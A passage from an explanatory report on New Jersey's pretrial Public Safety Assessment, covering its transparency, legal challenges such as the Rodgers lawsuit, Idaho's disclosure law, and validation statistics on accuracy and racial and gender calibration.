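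Either side can appeal. Under *C.W.*, the higher court overturns a judge's weighing of the facts only for an abuse of discretion, but it decides for itself whether the judge applied the law correctly. A clear mistake about the rules, such as the definition of a pending charge, is therefore easier to challenge than a judge's view that a defendant is dangerous.

### The 2023 committee

In January 2023 Rabner reconvened the committee whose 2014 report had led to the reform. Its members, who included prosecutors, police, public defenders and civil rights groups, unanimously preferred the new system to cash bail, but they were concerned about people whom police arrested repeatedly.

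The committee's data give some support to Step 8. Among defendants released in 2021 who had no pending charges when police arrested them, 80.4 percent had no further arrest before their case ended or the study stopped in October 2022. Fewer than half of those who met the Step 8 test avoided another arrest. The PSA gives the same points for one pending charge as for five, so the courts had a reason to consider repeated arrests separately. But the committee compared these defendants with people who had no pending charges. To justify a special rule for a second pending arrest, it also needed to show how much worse they did than people with only one pending arrest, which the PSA already counts.

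The committee was also troubled that police had issued summonses to 4,894 of the 7,258 released defendants who met the Step 8 test, or 67.4 percent. The New Jersey Judiciary took this as a sign that police were not following the guidance consistently. Police may have been inconsistent, but the figure exaggerates the problem because it leaves out defendants whom judges detained, all of whom had warrants. Also, 3,015 of the people with summonses faced charges for which no judge could have detained them.

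In 2022 police issued summonses in 72.7 percent of cases in Atlantic County and 34.7 percent in Essex County. Different crimes may explain part of the gap, but two people with the same score could still have very different chances of spending the night in jail depending on the county.

Several of the committee's 31 recommendations concerned the PSA. It wanted police to receive the preliminary version automatically, which the courts arranged that December, and to see more complete records from other states. Although the PSA's formula was public and simple, the committee also asked the courts to make the PSA documents "more readable and understandable" for police and others who use them.

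The committee asked the Legislature to require a recommendation to revoke the earlier release of people who meet the Step 8 test, and to let judges treat that recommendation as prima facie evidence. This would give a recommendation based on repeated arrests the same special status as the gun-crime recommendations. The committee also wanted more treatment for addiction and mental illness, so that judges would have an alternative to jail for these defendants.

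Finally, it urged the courts to use New Jersey data to make the PSA more accurate and reduce racial disparities. Researchers would examine its use of age, consider adding restraining orders as a factor, and test whether convictions and missed hearings should stop counting after some time.

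## What could be inspected and what could not

Anyone can check the addition in a PSA, but the Laura and John Arnold Foundation does not appear to have released the data and calculations used to set the point values.

| Part of the tool | Who can inspect it | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Nine factors, points and conversion tables | Anyone | 2016 |
| A defendant's own answers and scores | The judge, the prosecutor and the defense | 2017 |
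| The DMF | Anyone | 2018 at the latest |
| Failure rates for each score in the development data | Anyone | 2019 at the latest |
| Failure rates in New Jersey | Anyone, but only for some scores | The 2019 annual report at the latest |
| Development data, regression results and rejected versions | The foundation and its researchers | Apparently never released |
| The foundation's scoring software | Courts can run it but have no right to the source code | Current terms of use |
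| Local validation studies | Anyone, where the court or researchers publish them | Varies |

The source code matters little for adding up a defendant's points. It matters more for the earlier step, when New Jersey's program searches state databases for the defendant's records, because nobody can reproduce that search from the formula. To check the search, the defense has to compare its results with the defendant's actual history.

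### The case for calling the PSA transparent

The New Jersey Judiciary's public leaflet *Criminal Justice Reform in New Jersey* (2023) lists as a myth the belief that the PSA is a "secret" algorithm. The courts reply that police, prosecutors and public defenders can all see the results, that the public can hear them read aloud in court, and that the nine factors are online.

The leaflet answers concerns about secret scores well, but it doesn't explain how the foundation chose the points. It also calls the factors "bias-free," although the foundation's own Matt Alsdorf conceded that conviction records are not race-blind.

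Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research requires every assessment report to show the defendant's result on each of the nine factors and the three scores. A lawyer can see which answers produced an NCA score of 5, ask the client whether each one is right, and redo the sum. In Jonathan Mercedes's drug case, removing charges that Pretrial Services had wrongly counted as pending would have lowered his NCA score from 6 to 4. With a proprietary tool such as COMPAS, a lawyer could dispute the same input but could not calculate how much it had changed the score.

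People outside the courtroom can use the formula too. Mapping Pretrial Injustice, a website about pretrial risk tools, has a simulator that walks users through the PSA's scoring and ends in either a complaint-summons or a complaint-warrant. New Jersey's attorney general could argue about the definition of violence, and the Legislature could remove marijuana offenses from the score, because both knew what the score counted. R Street Institute's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* notes that tools like the PSA are simple enough that publishing them shows how they weigh each factor, whereas publishing a neural network would not be enough on its own.

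Because the DMF is also public, anyone can see and question a disagreement over detention. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research advises courts never to include detention in their rules for turning scores into recommendations, but New Jersey's rules include it in seven of their twelve steps. The state may have good reasons, since its law allows detention without bail.

Defendants cannot dispute a score until their first appearance, when the defense receives the PSA. By then, a defendant with a wrong score may have spent two days in jail because of it.

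### Contracts that kept courts silent

The foundation made the formula public in 2016, but its contracts still barred some courts from discussing the tool. San Francisco's Superior Court began using the PSA that year under a memorandum that prohibited it from disclosing "any information about the Tool," including its development and operation, according to TRAILS's *When Government Rules by Software, Citizens Are Left in the Dark*, a reprint of a Wired article from August 2017. Read literally, the clause prevented the court from repeating facts the foundation had already published.

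Two law professors, Robert Brauneis of George Washington University and Ellen Goodman of Rutgers, had found the memorandum while testing how much the public could learn about government algorithms. *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* describes their 42 open-records requests in 23 states about six prediction programs. They asked 16 courts about the PSA. Five sent at least some documents, and four of those five, including San Francisco's, said their agreements with the foundation prevented them from discussing the tool and its use. New Jersey's courts refused the request. Documents from Florida were more useful because they included failure rates by score.

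Many governments across the six programs also told the professors that they had no relevant records. If that was true, they had adopted tools that affect people's liberty or safety without writing down how they chose them. Goodman told Wired that most of the governments did not seem to have the expertise to answer the questions, and that she came to sympathize with them. She was less sympathetic about the contracts, in which she thought it was obvious "who held the pen in the contracting process."

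A spokeswoman for the foundation said it had at first required confidentiality so that governments or rivals would not use or copy the tool without permission. That is a plausible reason to restrict who could use the PSA, but a weak reason to stop a court from explaining how it used the tool. A license can forbid copying and still allow discussion, and the foundation's current terms work roughly this way. The reason became weaker still once the formula was public, since a rival could copy the points from the foundation's own document.

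By August 2017 the foundation said it no longer required confidentiality and would gladly amend the old agreements. San Francisco's court had not yet changed its agreement, according to TRAILS. The confidentiality clause was still in force when the error in Lamonte Mims's score became news and the public had the most reason to ask how the court used the tool.

### What a published formula cannot tell the public

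Brauneis and Goodman distinguish between disclosing an algorithm and giving the public enough information to judge it. They concluded that agencies can usually achieve meaningful transparency without releasing code that qualifies as a trade secret. But they wanted three other things:

- Governments should keep records of what they want an algorithm to achieve, how they use it and how they test it.
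- Contractors should tell the agency enough about how they developed it.
- Agencies and courts should treat trade secrecy as a limited exception to disclosure.

The PSA's formula alone does not explain why its violence flag starts where it does. The 2016 document shows that the flag starts at four points. A later version from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation shows that the flag is based on a six-step scale, with steps 1 to 3 meaning "no" and steps 4 to 6 meaning "yes." According to Stanford Law School, the rate of new violent charges in the development data rose only from 3.9 percent at step 3 to 4.3 percent at step 4. The designers evidently did not set the cutoff at a large jump in risk. They may have wanted to flag a certain share of defendants, but their public accounts do not explain the choice.

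Any cutoff for the flag involves a trade-off. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 released defendants will face a new violent charge. A cutoff of four points might flag 100 people, including 12 of the 60, while a cutoff of three might flag 250, including 24 of the 60. The lower cutoff identifies 12 more people who will face a violent charge, but it also flags 138 more who will not. Choosing between them requires a judgment about how much liberty to give up for how much safety. The formula shows which cutoff the designers chose, but not how many errors they expected or what they would have gained by moving it.

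Goodman thought the public needed this kind of information more urgently than code. She wanted the foundation to describe its data and analysis and to release the results of any tests it had used to tune the scores. She and Brauneis had asked the foundation for this in March 2017, and it had not answered.

A court can test the finished score on its own defendants without knowing the regression coefficients behind the points. It can check whether people with higher scores fail more often and whether the rates are similar across racial groups. This local validation is important for judging accuracy, but it tests only the version that the designers released. It can't show whether they rejected another version that was nearly as accurate and treated some group better.

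Fuller disclosure was possible. When the professors asked Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, about an algorithm that helps child-welfare workers decide which reports to investigate, the county produced a document on how the designers had developed and tested it.

### What has become public since 2017

The foundation told Wired that it was assembling a dataset that outside researchers could use to evaluate the PSA. It does not appear to have released one, but it did open up the tool in other ways. In *Arnold Foundation Seeks Partners for Expansion of Risk Assessment, Field-Shaping Research Agenda* (2018), Arnold Ventures announced a five-year plan for researchers to study the PSA in ten jurisdictions. They would test its accuracy, measure its effects and develop possible new algorithms, including separate ones for drunk driving, domestic violence and sex crimes.

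That July the foundation put its implementation guides and research summaries on a public website. It also created a board of seven outside experts to offer "greater transparency and objectivity," according to Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial Risk Assessment Now Available to All Interested Jurisdictions* (2018). The board included people capable of finding fault with the score, such as Cathy O'Neil, whose book *Weapons of Math Destruction* criticizes harmful algorithms, and the psychologist Jennifer Skeem. Their main job was to advise on new research proposals, but the foundation's own board decided which ones to fund. The duties listed in the announcement did not include auditing the original development work.

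Some of the most specific answers about that work came out because outsiders asked for them. The 2019 factsheet from Stanford Law School includes the failure rate for every score in the development data and Christopher Lowenkamp's explanation of the rounded odds ratios. According to the factsheet, the researchers had also calculated true and false positive rates, which measure how often a score correctly or wrongly marks someone as a risk. The factsheet does not give those rates, which would help an outsider assess trade-offs like the one over the violence flag.

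Researchers have published many local studies since then, and Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) collects them online. Its *PSA Research Summary* (2021) describes new ones as "frequently emerging." For Pierce County, Washington, APPR reports that 36 percent of people stayed in jail and gives the share who scored 5 or 6 on each scale. Readers need such figures to judge how many people a rule change would affect. The University of New Mexico's Institute for Social Research tested the score across the state and published the results in *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*.

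New Jersey tests the PSA every year but publishes only a few of the results. In the New Jersey Judiciary's *Report to the Governor and the Legislature* for 2019, the section on the PSA's performance gives rates of new charges for people with NCA scores of 1 and 6, and rates of new violent charges for people with and without the flag. The same section in the New Jersey Courts report for 2022 to 2024 covers the same groups. Neither section gives a rate for NCA scores of 2 to 5 or for any FTA score.

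New Jersey most needs evidence on the missing scores because police generally seek a warrant when either score reaches 3, and the DMF's monitoring levels become stricter as NCA scores rise from 3 to 5. Readers of the annual reports can confirm that people with a 6 are charged far more often than people with a 1, but they cannot check whether people with a 3 fail often enough, compared with people with a 2, to justify a night in jail.

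The courts' own researchers do this testing. They have better access to the records than anyone else and no obvious reason to get it wrong. But an outsider would need the case data to repeat their work, because the published summaries are too short.

When the development records are closed, even basic facts about the score's origins can become muddled. In the 2019 report, the New Jersey Judiciary wrote that researchers had developed the PSA from national data and validated it with New Jersey data. In the later report, New Jersey Courts wrote that researchers had used New Jersey cases as well as national data for both design and testing. The earlier wording fits better with the list of nine datasets, none of which came from New Jersey's state courts. The later wording is probably careless, but someone who read only that report could think the designers had fitted the score partly to New Jersey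 defendants.

National rules do not require courts to publish more. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research recommends that each court validate the PSA before using it, or after one year if that isn't possible, and again every few years. Validation is only a "best practice," while the ban on changing the points is a core requirement.

### Who controls the formula

The foundation owns the PSA's formula, but anyone can read it and the foundation charges nothing for its use. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance's profile of the PSA lists the tool as proprietary, which here refers to ownership.

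Under Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's current *Terms of Use*, courts may not change the factors, weights or scoring rules unless the foundation agrees in writing. The foundation can withdraw permission to use the PSA "for any reason or no reason at all." It can also demand, on 21 days' notice, to see materials that show how a court is using it. The court has no matching right to inspect the foundation's development records or source code.

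Some of this control is sensible. If a county added two points for unemployment without saying so and still called the result a PSA, it would mislead defendants, and the national studies would no longer apply to its score. But the same rules stop a county from using its own data to correct a wrong weight unless the foundation agrees.

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Scoring App* describes the free software for courts that don't have their own system. Each court runs the software on its own server, so defendants' records stay there, and only people the court designates can use it. Companies that help courts use the PSA have a license that forbids them to reverse engineer the software, though this hardly matters for the points, which are already public.

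### Idaho's transparency law

In 2019 Idaho became the first state to pass a law specifically about transparency in pretrial risk assessment, according to *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019), by the privacy group EPIC. The law took effect on July 1 of that year. Its sponsor, Republican state representative Greg Chaney, objected to companies using trade secrecy to hide how they calculated people's risk.

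The first version of Chaney's bill required risk assessment tools to be "free of bias." Opponents asked whether this would block reforms that relied on them. Chaney said he would rather lose the tools than use biased ones, but the revised bill instead let people find and challenge bias themselves. It passed the Idaho House unanimously, as MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools* describes.

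Idaho's statute *Pretrial risk assessment tools* does not apply in New Jersey, but its three main clauses provide a useful test of the PSA. The first opens to "public inspection, auditing, and testing" everything the builder used to build or validate the tool, along with later data and written policies on the tool's use and validation. The PSA would meet part of this clause, because New Jersey publishes its definitions and the DMF, and the foundation publishes its guides. But the clause would also require access to the development data, the regression results and the case data behind New Jersey's yearly tests, which do not appear to be public.

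Full compliance with the clause would raise a privacy problem. The development data came from the criminal records of hundreds of thousands of people, and the clause has no exception for privacy. Removing names might not protect these people, because someone's age, county, charges and arrest dates can identify them. A court could reasonably limit access to approved researchers, but that would fall short of the public inspection the law provides for. Privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold coefficients or a description of rejected models, because they identify nobody.

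Under the second clause, a party to a criminal case can review all the calculations and data used to produce the defendant's score if the court considered the tool. New Jersey comes close to meeting this requirement because both sides get the PSA and the defendant's court history, and the formula is public. A defendant who wanted to know why a pending charge adds three points would have to rely on the first clause instead.

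The third clause bars builders and users from using trade secrets or other intellectual property to block discovery of these materials in a criminal or civil case. Discovery is how each side in a case obtains evidence from the other. The old San Francisco agreement is the kind of obstacle Chaney wanted to remove. The PSA's current terms do not clearly conflict with the clause, because a foundation can own a formula and still hand over its records under a court order. Whether the PSA complied would depend on how the foundation responded to a request for those records.

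California's approach, also from 2019, is the closest parallel to Idaho's law but requires less disclosure. The state budget act for that year funded pretrial projects, with the aim of expanding the use of tools that make "their factors, weights, and studies publicly available," according to the Sacramento County Probation Department's study of the PSA. The PSA can meet that standard even if its development data are not released. Together with SB 36, the state's law on validation, the budget act lets the public see the formula and how well it performs. Idaho's law would also let people examine how the designers developed the formula.

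### The Rodgers lawsuit

A lawsuit over a 2017 murder raised the question of whether the foundation could be legally responsible for a flaw in the score. On April 5, New Jersey state police arrested Jules Black for having a gun as a convicted felon. A judge released him the next day without money bail. Three days later, according to the lawsuit, he murdered Christian Rodgers, who was 26.

Rodgers's mother, June Rodgers, blamed the release on a low PSA score and sued the foundation under the New Jersey Products Liability Act, which makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm that defective products cause. She argued that the PSA was defective because it did not count gun possession or sex crimes as signs of risk.

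The open formula made that argument easier, because her lawyers could see that a gun charge adds no points without needing the foundation's files. Outsiders can also work out part of Black's assessment. The charge implies an earlier felony conviction, which adds one raw point on each scale, so correct FTA and NCA scores would both have been at least 2.

The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey dismissed *June Rodgers v. Laura and John Arnold Foundation* in June 2019 for two main reasons. It found that the PSA was not a product because it was information and guidance, which the First Amendment protects as speech. It also found that Rodgers had not plausibly shown that the PSA caused the death, because the bail judge had to consider other information and was free to reject the recommendation.

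A federal appeals court agreed in March 2020 that the PSA was not a product. In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie*, Krause (2020) wrote for the court that the foundation did not distribute the PSA commercially and that a formula is neither tangible property nor anything like it. The court added that a thing can cause harm or fail at its purpose without being a product under the act. It did not decide whether the score had caused the death.

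The decision leaves open some lawsuits over risk scores, and the appeals court did not issue it as binding precedent. Rodgers did not contest the finding that the PSA was noncommercial, and she accepted that her other claims depended on the product claim. The courts therefore never decided whether someone could sue a developer for negligence, for example by showing that it had ignored evidence of a bad weight. A company that sold its tool could not argue that the tool was noncommercial, but it could still argue that a formula is not tangible. Neither court relied on the PSA's formula being public, so a secret formula might have received the same protection.

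Under the trial court's reasoning on causation, the more freedom a judge has to disagree with the PSA, the harder it is to hold the foundation that developed it responsible for a bad decision, yet judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings. A defendant can appeal detention and correct a mistake in the score, but has no similar way to make the foundation justify the number of points it assigned to a pending charge.

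Political pressure is more promising. The Act requires the state's top court administrator to approve the risk assessment instrument, so the courts could choose another one, and the Legislature has already changed what the PSA may count. In 2023 the reconvened committee asked the courts to examine how the PSA uses age and whether old convictions should stop adding points. Making these smaller changes could be harder, because under the current terms of use New Jersey would need the foundation's written permission, unless the state has a separate agreement that allows them.

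## How well the scores predict

Whether New Jersey should change the PSA's points depends partly on how well the current ones predict. Defendants with higher scores generally do miss court or face new charges more often, in New Jersey and in the other places researchers have checked. But the scores are only moderately good at distinguishing defendants who will do so from those who won't, and most defendants with the violence flag face no new violent charge before their case ends.

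### Testing a score

Researchers validate the PSA using past defendants whom judges released before trial. They calculate each person's scores from the records that existed at the time of the arrest, then check whether the person missed court or faced a new charge before the case ended.

Researchers can calculate the failure rate at each score, which should rise as scores increase from 1 to 6. They can also test calibration, which means checking whether a given score has the same failure rate in every group.

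To measure how well a score ranks people, researchers use the AUC, short for "area under the curve." It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who failed had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. Suppose that two defendants who missed court had scores of 5 and 3, and three who came to court had scores of 4, 3 and 1. That makes six pairs. The 5 is higher than all three, while the other defendant's 3 is higher than the 1, ties with the 3 and is lower than the 4:

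$$\text{AUC} = \frac{3 + 1.5}{6} = 0.75$$

Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. The AUC barely depends on how common failure is, so two counties can have nearly the same AUC even if defendants in one fail twice as often at every score.

### Failure rates at each score

Slides from North Carolina Courts give the failure rates in the data behind the PSA. Kentucky, the first place to use the score, is a good comparison. *Public safety assessment: Predictive utility and differential prediction by race in Kentucky* (DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2020) tested the PSA there. A longer 2018 version of the study covers 164,597 cases from July 2013 to December 2014 in which judges released the defendant. The New Jersey figures in the table are for arrests in 2023, and the state publishes them only for NCA scores of 1 and 6.

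| Score | FTA, development data | FTA, Kentucky | NCA, development data | NCA, Kentucky | NCA, New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7.5% | 10% | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 15% | 9.7% | 15% | 6.8% | – |
| 3 | 20% | 13.9% | 23% | 10.9% | – |
| 4 | 31% | 19.8% | 30% | 15.1% | – |
| 5 | 35% | 26.5% | 48% | 19.7% | – |
| 6 | 40% | 32.1% | 55% | 26.3% | 66.2% |

Higher scores reliably go with higher rates of new arrests or charges, but the rate for the same score can differ greatly from place to place. About a quarter of Kentucky defendants with a New Criminal Activity (NCA) score of 6 had a new arrest, while two-thirds of New Jersey defendants with that score faced a new charge. New Jersey Courts reports rates of 11.6 percent for a score of 1 and 58.2 percent for a score of 6 for arrests in 2021, and 13.0 and 58.7 percent for 2022. APPR's *PSA Research* reports 9 and 53 percent for arrests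 in 2018.

New Jersey defendants have more time in which to fail, so higher failure rates there do not necessarily mean that they commit more crimes. The state follows them until the case ends or until October 31 of the year after the arrest, which can be up to 22 months. The average pretrial period for 2023 was 337 days, whereas DeMichele and colleagues put the usual period at six to nine months or less. If 3 percent of a group's remaining members fail each month, 11 percent will have failed after four months and 28 percent after eleven, even though nobody has become more dangerous. Failure rates also vary because police differ in how readily they make arrests and states differ in which offenses they count.

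Rates of missed court dates vary just as much. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) reports that in New Mexico, 10 percent of felony defendants with a failure-to-appear score of 1 missed court, compared with 51.5 percent of those with a score of 6. Video hearings have helped keep New Jersey's overall court appearance rate above 90 percent since 2020. Comparing that rate with rates elsewhere is risky because, as Bechtel and colleagues point out, some places count missed hearings and others count defendants who missed at least one. If 100 defendants have five hearings each and 20 of them miss one, the failure rate is 4 percent by the first method and 20 percent by the second.

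A judge therefore cannot turn a score into a probability without local figures.

### What the violence flag means for 1,000 people

In the development data, 7 percent of defendants had the violence flag. Police arrested 7.2 percent of these people for a new violent crime, compared with 2.4 percent of people without the flag. Applied to 1,000 released defendants, those rates give roughly the following numbers:

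| | New violent arrest | No new violent arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| No flag | 22 | 908 | 930 |
| Total | 27 | 973 | 1,000 |

People with the flag are three times as likely to be arrested for violence as people without it, yet 65 of the 70 who have it are not. People without the flag account for 22 of the violent arrests, which is most of them, because there are so many more people in that group. If judges had detained all 70 people with the flag, they would have prevented about five violent arrests, but they would also have jailed 65 people who would not have been arrested for violence.

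This is a general problem with predicting rare events. A tool that never flagged anyone would be correct for 973 of the 1,000 people, while the PSA's flag is correct for 913. But a tool that never flags anyone gives the judge no information, so its higher accuracy doesn't make the PSA's flag useless. Even a much better flag would usually be wrong about the people it marked. If it marked 20 of the 27 people who had a violent arrest, along with 65 others, fewer than a quarter of those flagged would have a violent arrest.

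New Jersey's rates are higher than those in the development data. Of the defendants arrested in 2023 and then released, 20.3 percent of those with the flag faced a new violent charge, compared with 7.7 percent of those without it. Even the 7.7 percent is slightly higher than the rate for defendants with the flag in the development data. New Jersey's longer follow-up and its broad list of violent offenses, which includes simple assault, probably explain part of the difference.

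Four out of five released defendants with the flag faced no new violent charge. This matters because the DMF recommends against release for most people with both the flag and a current violent charge. Those people may be riskier than the average person with the flag, but the state's annual reports do not include a separate rate for them.

### Results from other states

Researchers often call an AUC of 0.55 to 0.63 fair, 0.64 to 0.70 good and anything higher excellent. These labels come from reviews of criminal justice tools, so "good" means good for a field in which prediction is difficult. With an AUC of 0.65, the score wrongly ranks a pair of defendants, one who had the predicted outcome and one who did not, about 35 percent of the time, if a tie counts as half a mistake.

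| Place | FTA | NCA | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Fulton County, Georgia | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Thurston County, Washington | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Bernalillo County, New Mexico, 2017–2020 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

APPR reports AUCs from 0.55 to 0.68 for studies up to 2021. The lowest is for missed court dates in Harris County, Texas. The PSA also predicted missed court dates weakly in Pierce County, Washington, and Zottola and colleagues advised Pennington County, South Dakota, to limit its use of the failure-to-appear score in decisions about services. Severson and Ferguson, in *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, extended the Bernalillo data to 22,387 felony cases and found AUCs from 0.58 to 0.69.

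The Kentucky figure for violence is more flattering than it looks. It measures the six-step scale behind the flag, but judges see only the flag. Of the 1,826 violent arrests in Kentucky, 325 involved people with the flag, or 17.8 percent. From the published rates, about 6.5 percent of the people without a violent arrest also had it. For a yes-or-no mark, the AUC is the average of the share of failures it catches and the share of successes it leaves unmarked:

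$$\text{AUC of the flag} \approx \frac{0.178 + 0.935}{2} \approx 0.56$$

Reducing the six-step result to a yes or no discards much of the information, so judges would learn more from the step itself. Even a person at the top step, however, would be unlikely to be arrested for a violent crime.

The studies also raise doubts about age, one of the nine factors. Being under 23 adds two points to the NCA score, but in Kentucky its correlation with a new arrest was 0.000. The second Bernalillo study also found that the age factors had almost no predictive power. These findings are not conclusive, because young defendants have had less time to build up a criminal record and could still be riskier than older people with the same record. A simple correlation would not show this. Still, the findings give New Jersey a good reason to carry out the review of the age factor that its reconvened committee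 requested in 2023.

Few of these studies are fully independent of the PSA's makers. The foundation supplied the Kentucky data after the developers had matched defendants to their criminal records. In Lucas County, Ohio, Christopher Lowenkamp helped test the score he had designed, although he and his co-authors reported that they could not reproduce the results of an earlier study there.

### Results by race and gender

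Kentucky's failure rates by race show how a score can be well calibrated for one outcome and poorly calibrated for another.

| Score | FTA, Black | FTA, white | NCA, Black | NCA, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4% | 6.7% | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 11.8% | 9.3% | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 13.8% | 8.9% | 11.4% |
| 4 | 19.7% | 20.0% | 14.8% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 26.5% | 18.7% | 20.0% |
| 6 | 31.0% | 32.4% | 25.7% | 26.5% |

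The FTA score is worse at distinguishing who will miss court among Black defendants (AUC 0.612) than among white defendants (0.655). The main problem is at low scores, where Black defendants miss court more often than white defendants with the same score. This understates their risk, so it is unlikely to cause anyone to be jailed wrongly. The NCA score slightly overstates Black defendants' risk relative to that of white defendants, who had more new arrests at every score.

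Black defendants had higher arrest rates for violence than white defendants at every step, although the gaps at the top two steps could be due to chance. The AUC was 0.631 for Black defendants and 0.666 for white defendants. DeMichele and colleagues call this difference insignificant because they required a result that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 times. Chance would produce this one 15 times in 1,000, which many researchers would count as significant.

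According to APPR, the study found that the NCA and violence scores predict "equally well" for Black and white people. The AUCs fit that summary by the study's own standard, but the summary leaves out the finding that race still helped predict both outcomes among people with the same score.

In Lucas County, Black people with low failure-to-appear (FTA) scores also missed court more often than white people with the same scores, while Black people with the highest scores missed it less often than white people with those scores. In Harris County, racial differences on the FTA score were small or inconsistent, which fits the reassuring results from Fulton County. In Bernalillo County, however, the violence flag performed poorly for Black defendants.

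DeMichele, Silver and colleagues looked at race and gender together in *Testing Predictive Biases at the Intersection of Race-Ethnicity and Sex*. Using data on 26,336 people from three counties, they concluded that the PSA was a valid and consistent predictor for Black, white and Hispanic men and women. Only one of the counties recorded Hispanic ethnicity, so there is less evidence for Hispanic defendants.

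Missing data often make it hard to test the scores. The 2025 New Mexico study began with 53,268 cases but could use only 10,872 to test the predictions, mostly because jail records were poor, and race was missing for 64.6 percent of those cases. New Jersey has data on race, but its latest annual report gives no failure rates by race for people with the same PSA score.

Gender makes the most difference in predicting violence. In Kentucky, men and women missed court at the same overall rate and had similar rates of new arrests at each NCA score. But at the third step of the violence scale, 1.5 percent of men and 0.7 percent of women had a violent arrest, and at the top step the rates were 4.0 and 2.2 percent. The comparison at the top step is uncertain because only eight women there had a violent arrest.

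Researchers disagree about whether the Kentucky data show bias by sex. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020) describes the PSA as harsher for women because of the violence score. DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Where's the bias*, report no evidence of bias by sex. The first view seems more accurate for violence, since women have a lower risk than men at every score, though only by a percentage point or two.

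### Why equal calibration produces unequal errors

Even a perfectly calibrated score can be wrong more often about one group than another. In each of two invented groups of 100 released defendants, 40 percent of people with a high score fail, as do 10 percent of people with a low score. The only difference is that group A has 50 people with high scores and group B has 20.

| | Group A | Group B |
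|---|---|---|
| High score, failed | 20 | 8 |
| High score, did not fail | 30 | 12 |
| Low score, failed | 5 | 8 |
| Low score, did not fail | 45 | 72 |
| Overall failure rate | 25% | 16% |

Among people who did not fail, 30 of 75 in group A and 12 of 84 in group B had a high score, for false positive rates of 40 and 14 percent. A person who did not fail was almost three times as likely to have a high score in group A as in group B. Among people who failed, 5 of 25 in group A and 8 of 16 in group B did not have a high score, for false negative rates of 20 and 50 percent.

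No clever redesign can remove this conflict. Let $p$ be a group's failure rate, $v$ the share of people with high scores who fail, and $m$ the false negative rate. The number of correct high scores per person is $p(1-m)$. For each of these there are $(1-v)/v$ mistaken ones, and dividing by the share of people who do not fail gives:

$$\text{False positive rate} = \frac{p(1-m)}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v}$$

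If $v$ is the same for both groups but $p$ differs, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, except in special cases such as perfect prediction. DeMichele and colleagues credit the general proofs to Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and to Alexandra Chouldechova, who were responding to a dispute about another risk tool.

Designers could equalize the false positive rates by using a stricter cutoff for group A, but then two people with the same risk would get different results because of their group. Calibration seems the better standard if the aim is to tell a judge how risky someone is. The unequal errors still harm group A, especially if its higher failure rate partly reflects heavier policing. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* criticizes the foundation for never stating how it handled this trade-off, which left outsiders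 to infer from work on Kentucky that it preferred calibration.

In Lucas County, the PSA's false positives were more common among Black people than among others, and its false negatives were more common among women than among men.

Courts can reduce the harm from a score's errors by changing how they use it. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment Tools Are Flawed* describes a Center for Court Innovation test of a different tool on New York City data. Among people who were not later arrested, the tool rated almost a quarter of Black defendants as high risk, compared with 17 percent of Hispanic and 10 percent of white defendants. The researchers then simulated a policy in which judges released everyone charged with a misdemeanor or nonviolent felony and used the tool only for more serious charges. In the simulation, the racial gap in false positives almost disappeared, and pretrial detention fell by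 more than half. These results might not hold in New Jersey, where the DMF already considers the charge but often uses it to recommend detention.

### What the tests miss

The selective labels problem affects these tests as well as the development data. People who stayed in jail until their case ended made up 31.5 percent of defendants in Kentucky and 40 percent in Fulton County. The share of missing outcomes is largest at the top of the scale. In one set of about 30,000 defendants that North Carolina Courts present, judges released 89.7 percent of people who scored 1 on both scales but 41.2 percent of those who scored 6 on both.

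If judges released only the safest people who scored a 6, the published failure rate for that score is lower than it would be if everyone with a 6 were released. Bechtel and colleagues suggest that this is one reason pretrial tools have predicted less well than their designers hoped.

Using the score can also change the outcomes researchers measure. A New Jersey defendant with a high NCA score may have to attend frequent meetings or wear an ankle monitor. If this monitoring prevents new crimes, the score will look less accurate than it is. The three-county study avoided this problem because the courts there were not yet using the PSA.

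Most of these studies test the formula rather than the scores judges saw. New Jersey's researchers calculate a separate "research PSA" for everyone charged, including people issued a summons, and the Kentucky researchers calculated the scores themselves. If court staff misread records, the scores judges see will predict less well than the published results suggest. Bechtel and colleagues found almost no research on how consistently staff score defendants.

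As with the development data, the outcome measured is an arrest or charge rather than a crime. Fewer than half of reported violent crimes lead to an arrest, so the rate of new violence is probably higher than the rate of violent arrests.

Expunged cases are also missing from New Jersey's data because the courts delete them from their systems. A 2019 law sped up expungement for cases that end without a conviction, and a 2021 law automatically expunged many marijuana convictions. New Jersey Courts say that people whose low-level complaints were deleted were generally less likely to be rearrested, so the deletions probably make the state's failure rates look too high. If most of these people had low scores, the deletions would raise the failure rate for a score of 1 in particular and make the PSA look slightly worse at separating low risk from high risk.

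The points could also become outdated. They are based on cases that began between 2001 and 2011, before video hearings and New Jersey's own reform. In the state's results, people who score 6 are still about six times as likely to face a new charge as people who score 1, so there is little sign that the ranking has stopped working. But some factors can stop being useful even if the overall ranking holds.

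Old convictions may be one source of racial disparity in the scores. A 2023 study that APPR summarizes rescored defendants in a large jurisdiction using only the last one to ten years of their criminal history. The NCA score predicted just as well, and it rated a smaller share of Black people as high risk. If New Jersey data gave the same result, the state could reduce a racial disparity by leaving out older history, without making the score less accurate.

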